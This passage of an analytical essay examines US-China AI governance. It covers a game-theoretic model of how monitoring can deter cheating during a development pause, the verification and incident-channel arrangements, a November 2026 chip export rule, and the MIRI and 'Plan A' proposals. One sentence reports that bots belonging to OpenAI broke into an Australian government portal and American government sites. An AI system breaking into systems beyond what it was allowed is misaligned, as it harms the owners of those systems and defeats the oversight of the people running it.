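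In an honest pause, both countries stop improving their systems but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep acquiring chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, while the speed of research doubles only once a year because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A follower that starts to cheat after two years therefore has sixteen times the computing power it started with, does research four times as fast, and catches up in 5.7 months.

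With Gan's payoffs, monitoring would deter cheating if the chance of catching it in time were at least about 32 per cent. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but only 1 if it is caught in time, because the other country restarts. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which falls to the 2.5 from complying when *p* reaches 0.7/2.2.

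If inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of uncovering it within *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. That chance reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is about 0.383. If *w* halves, *m* has to double to keep the chance the same.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
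|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to about 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would rather race than accept that cost. Both would also race if each expected the other to, so the model can show when cooperation is possible but not whether it will happen.

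The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Cooperation remains possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
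| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | It never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The example assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up, so that figure does not mark a breakdown.

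*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by a single author. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, from which he derives the payoffs. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would at first rather stay behind than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable until month 6.1, and cooperation is possible only between then and month 10.4. If the simulated danger is much lower, cooperation ends almost at once, because the countries gain too little from it to justify the monitoring.

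The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day pulls ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced systems first. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to make a military threat.

Just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive would not reliably stop it, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's baseline cost. That cost covers only resources and leaves out the trade-off between transparency and security.

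Negotiators should therefore not rely on the specific numbers of months, but the mechanism is worth taking seriously. Whenever a pause lets the means of cheating accumulate, a detection standard that was adequate at the start will eventually fail. In Gan's example, inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. The parties could tighten the standard on a fixed schedule or plan an earlier restart. They could also limit the supply of new chips, because the time inspectors have to detect cheating shrinks only while computing power grows.

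### What to prepare

Suppose an agreement would take a year to explain, two years to draft, two to test the inspections and two to ratify. If governments start only when a clear warning comes, three years before the disaster, they will not finish in time. They could just finish if they had already done the drafting and testing, because only three years of work would remain.

Verification tools are a good place to start, because scientists can develop them before governments reach an agreement. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of experts to work out how seismic stations could detect underground nuclear tests. The group ran international trials for years before governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never come into force, but its monitoring network has detected all six North Korean tests.

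Agreed triggers save time that governments would otherwise spend arguing about whether a warning is serious enough. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finding even one case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For AI, a trigger might be an unregistered data centre above a certain size. False alarms are a danger, and Gan's model leaves them out. If inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation each month, the chance of at least one false report during a three-year pause is 30 per cent. A trigger should therefore start an urgent inspection before it releases any state from the agreement.

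Draft texts take little work to prepare, and a rejected draft may be useful a year later, as happened with the test ban. But the drafters may misjudge the technology, as Oppenheimer's group did when it relied on "denatured" fuel. That is another reason to keep technical limits in an annex that members can update.

Emergency procedures should state who can act, how soon they must meet and what they may do before a full vote, and officials need to rehearse them. In Gan's example, each month the leader needs to restart shortens the period of possible cooperation by about four months, so slow paperwork could do as much damage as poor inspection.

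Incident channels let governments explain an accident before a rival mistakes it for an attack, but only if the rival answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages and named duty officers would make silence less likely, though a government can still choose not to talk.

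### When readiness is itself a danger

People who would abuse emergency powers can gain control of them, a danger Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the law for years, the system would be hard to dismantle.

Preparations can also frighten a rival. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in eastern Europe on higher alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack. An AI agreement would have a similar problem. A country that kept staff and computers ready to restart within a week could respond quickly if another country broke out of the agreement, but it could break out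 just as quickly itself.

This is a reason to be selective about what to keep ready. A seismic station, a draft treaty or a telephone line gives a rival little to fear, so governments can prepare these before trust improves. The capacity to restart a weapons or AI programme is more threatening, so the parties should agree on its size and let each other's inspectors monitor it. A standing force would be the most provocative and the easiest to abuse, so the parties should create one only if slower penalties could not stop a breakout in time.

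## Apply the steps to the United States, China and advanced AI

The most concrete agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI is a line for reporting incidents, which neither has much reason to fear. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, but they have not limited what either country may build.

### What both governments confirm

In May, the two leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Their September meeting in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that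 the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

The accounts of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November don't match as well.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Agreed, with the next exchange "by November" | Agreed, with the next exchange "in November" |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
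| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
| Regulation (Shenzhen) | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Xi called for closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

Bessent's claim appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention an agreement on military AI. Beijing may consider Xi's general remark equivalent to the agreement Bessent described, or it may not have agreed to anything so specific. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published a narrower commitment by Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

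Bessent also described two different rules, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be difficult, since a weapon that waits for a human may differ from one that does not only in its software.

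The incident channel may not be working yet. In mid-November, VOA noted that Bessent had described plans for it but had not said whether it was working. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details. Neither government appears to have announced its opening since then.

It is also unclear which incidents the two countries would report, as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Veja reports that bots belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. If one broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. The channel would help only if Washington already knew what had happened and Beijing believed the American explanation.

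### The November chip rule

A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule would stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

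Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, and that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

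This is the hegemonic route on a small scale, because Washington is using its control of a product that data centres need to set a rule for them worldwide. Its legal authority to do so is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously said export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

The rule could help a later agreement because data centres will have to record who their customers are and who owns them, which inspectors would also want to know. But it could also hinder one, because Washington will learn about China's computing power from these records while Beijing learns nothing about America's.

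The restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips. Asia Times (2026) describes this as the consensus view in China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were many years behind. If they catch up, tracking new chips will require far more cooperation from Beijing.

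### Two plans for slowing down

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement for a halt that could last decades. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

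The draft limits training runs by the number of calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Unrestricted |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is above the upper limit, so nobody could train another model that way. People could still use existing models. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

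Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also see a danger that authoritarian governments would misuse the controls, though they think the present course makes that danger greater.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let development continue for longer. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035. They then pause development until 2040 to work on safety. Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look*.

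Its most unusual feature is a way to undo progress if the deal collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how each side could destroy the computers that the other had added since the deal. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new computers, or those computers might be built in a third country within its reach. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

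Suppose each country has 10 units of computing power when it signs, then adds 90 more that its rival can switch off. If the deal collapses and both countries switch off each other's added units, each falls back to 10. This would remove much of the problem in Gan's model, where computing power builds up during a pause and leaves less time to respond.

But a country that secretly disabled the kill switch on its own computers could have 100 units against its rival's 10. Either government could also use the switches for blackmail, for example by threatening during a crisis over Taiwan to shut down computers that the other's economy depended on. The switches would therefore need protection from both the country that hosts the computers and the country that holds the switch.

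### Incentives and uncertainty

American leaders often describe AI as a contest with one winner. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins SI wins" and Bessent saying that the United States "must stay ahead". If they believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma that a single defection could decide. A Chinese promise of restraint would then do little to change American policy.

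Scher and colleagues expect a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and that shared harm makes restraint more attractive. In the earlier assurance game, whose payoffs were invented, two states that trusted each other held back once the risk from a lone racer passed about 6.7 per cent. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. But according to Veja, Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely positive, so the US government may think the risk is much lower.

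The two governments may find it easier to cooperate on preventing others from misusing AI. Bessent has said that one aim of the talks is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China may share that interest, since Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most capable models.

To limit their own AI, the United States and China would need to agree on a measure of danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, so they set their limit low. This follows the lesson of the threshold experiments, but the limit would gradually weaken as AI methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP three years from now could achieve what takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, twice what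 DeepSeek-R1 used.

Joint testing could show when to lower the limit. Bessent expects the two countries to use the dialogue to share their practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful, but they could still test different things and reach different conclusions.

The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize the evidence each year. Its mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so the panel's reports may have little influence in Washington.

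### Route and membership

The General Assembly also created the non-binding Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI in his APEC speech. Before the speech, Washington had reportedly planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), so there is no outcome yet. A new oversight body looks unlikely. China is promoting a global organization for AI cooperation, according to Semafor.

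Because Washington opposes a global regulator, any limits would probably have to start as a bargain between the United States and China, as they do in both plans. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

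Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can do this, but the superpowers kept their own nuclear arsenals while enforcing it. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries would also have to restrain themselves.

Taiwan complicates membership of a treaty. It manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones would require its help, but China does not recognize it as a state and would object to its signing. One solution might be for chip companies to report directly to the inspectors.

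The plans differ on who decides. If MIRI's two-member council required consensus, either country could block a finding that it had cheated. Plan A avoids a global regulator by having each country regulate its own companies while the others check that it does. This gives no central body dangerous powers, but it leaves open how governments would settle disputes over whether one of them had broken the rules.

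### Verification

The United States and China have no agreed way to inspect each other's AI projects. Both plans would start with chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize Plan A, report that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

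The remaining 1 per cent, about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, could still be dangerous. Plan A argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is persuasive while the open projects are advancing, but they would stop advancing during the planned pause from 2035 to 2040, and even a slow secret project might then overtake them.

Enforcing the MIRI draft would require detecting much smaller projects. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. Satellites reliably detect only data centres at least about ten times as large. The new American chip rule would not catch such a run either, because a Chinese company can use 750 chips before the rule's data-centre licence requirement applies, and those chips could finish the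 run in about 39 days.

Scher and colleagues would therefore combine several methods, including supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and espionage. This would improve the chance of finding a hidden project but also worsen the transparency-security trade-off.

The two plans differ most on research. MIRI would ban dangerous research, while Plan A would make most research public so that companies and governments could not hide a breakthrough. Some critics of Plan A would restrict what researchers can share, because they fear that researchers would discover and publish a method that made superintelligence possible on ordinary computers.

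Plan A's defenders reply that it also includes measures to slow such discoveries, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Secrecy also might not stop the two governments from using the discoveries. If American and Chinese scientists worked in each other's laboratories, as one critic proposes, both governments would learn of an efficient new method and either could use it in secret. Plan A also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, and acknowledges that it might be better.

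Scher and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods could weaken their agreement too, although they think it would have been technically sufficient in 2025.

### Enforcement

American chip controls are a powerful penalty, but they apply whether or not China limits its AI development. Suppose access to the chips is worth 10 to China and a dangerous project is worth 6. If China cannot get the chips either way, it gains 6 by going ahead with the project. If it could get the chips only by giving up the project, stopping would leave it 4 better off. For chip controls to enforce an AI agreement, the United States would have to offer to relax them, which American officials might see as giving up their lead.

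China has leverage too, because American industry depends on its rare earths. It restricted exports of them during the 2025 trade dispute. But both countries already use trade measures for other goals. Their current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapsed over farm goods or tariffs, they would have fewer penalties left to threaten over AI.

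The MIRI draft relies on export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and on disrupting a dangerous project if these fail. This approach could work against a small country, but using it against the United States or China would carry the same danger of war as the sabotage strategy discussed earlier. Plan A's kill switches, if they worked, would let a state respond without attacking its rival's territory.

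### Readiness

The American and Chinese militaries have more practice discussing accidents than the two countries' AI officials do. The militaries held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Even so, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) notes that progress on an accident-prevention memorandum has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

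Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent AI dialogue that draws on the maritime talks in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. That seems a sensible place to start, but politics can still interrupt them. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The AI incident channel should therefore stay open even when one side suspends the dialogue.

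The people answering the call would also need technical knowledge and authority. An official who could not find out what an AI system had done would be of limited help in a crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that can test AI models, holds security powers and has access to top leaders.

Draft agreements are further along than political support for them. Semafor said Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because its leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that others might turn it into a more appealing plan. Scher and colleagues also accept that political will is lacking, but want measures ready in case that changes. The test-ban talks before the Cuban missile crisis offer some support for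 this approach. However, having a draft ready does not make governments willing to sign it, and this one may be out of date by the time they are.

### Sharing ownership

Other proposals are meant to reduce the incentive to race by giving more countries a share in the result. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have proposed a multinational AI project modelled on Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members invested in the system and voted largely in proportion to their shares. The American member, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent, so the United States could lead while its partners shared ownership.

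This arrangement might suit American allies that make chips or the equipment for producing them. China would have little reason to join a project that its rival controlled. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and created a competing network, Intersputnik. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but there would still be a race with two superintelligence projects.

Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal (2025) would leave private companies to develop advanced AI under government oversight, while letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Shares could reduce enmity because each side would profit from the other's success. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, μ at 1 and no information about capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero.

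But they would not protect a country from a rival that used AI for military domination. A government could also freeze foreign shareholders' assets during a conflict, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. Bostrom's proposal could begin without a treaty, but Washington and Beijing would both have to allow more investment in an industry they consider vital to their security.

### How present arrangements score

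The scores in this table are judgements about the arrangements between the United States and China in early December 2026. A score of 0 means the two countries have nothing in place, 1 means talks or one-sided measures, 2 means an agreed measure that partly works, and 3 means an agreed measure that has worked in practice.

| Step | Score | Present position | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
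| Incentives | 1 | Both want to prevent accidents, but Washington still describes AI as a race to win | A joint statement of which outcomes both want to avoid |
| Uncertainty | 1 | Plans to exchange testing practices | Joint tests with results that both accept |
| Route | 1 | A bilateral dialogue with no power to set limits | A mandate to negotiate one specific limit |
| Membership | 1 | The two leading countries are talking | A role for the countries and companies that make chips |
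| Verification | 0 | Each relies on its own intelligence and records | A trial inspection of one data centre in each country |
| Enforcement | 0 | No agreed limit to enforce, and chip controls that don't depend on China's restraint | Penalties and rewards tied to an agreed limit |
| Readiness | 1 | An agreed incident channel, with no public sign that it works | Regular test calls and a published list of incidents to report |
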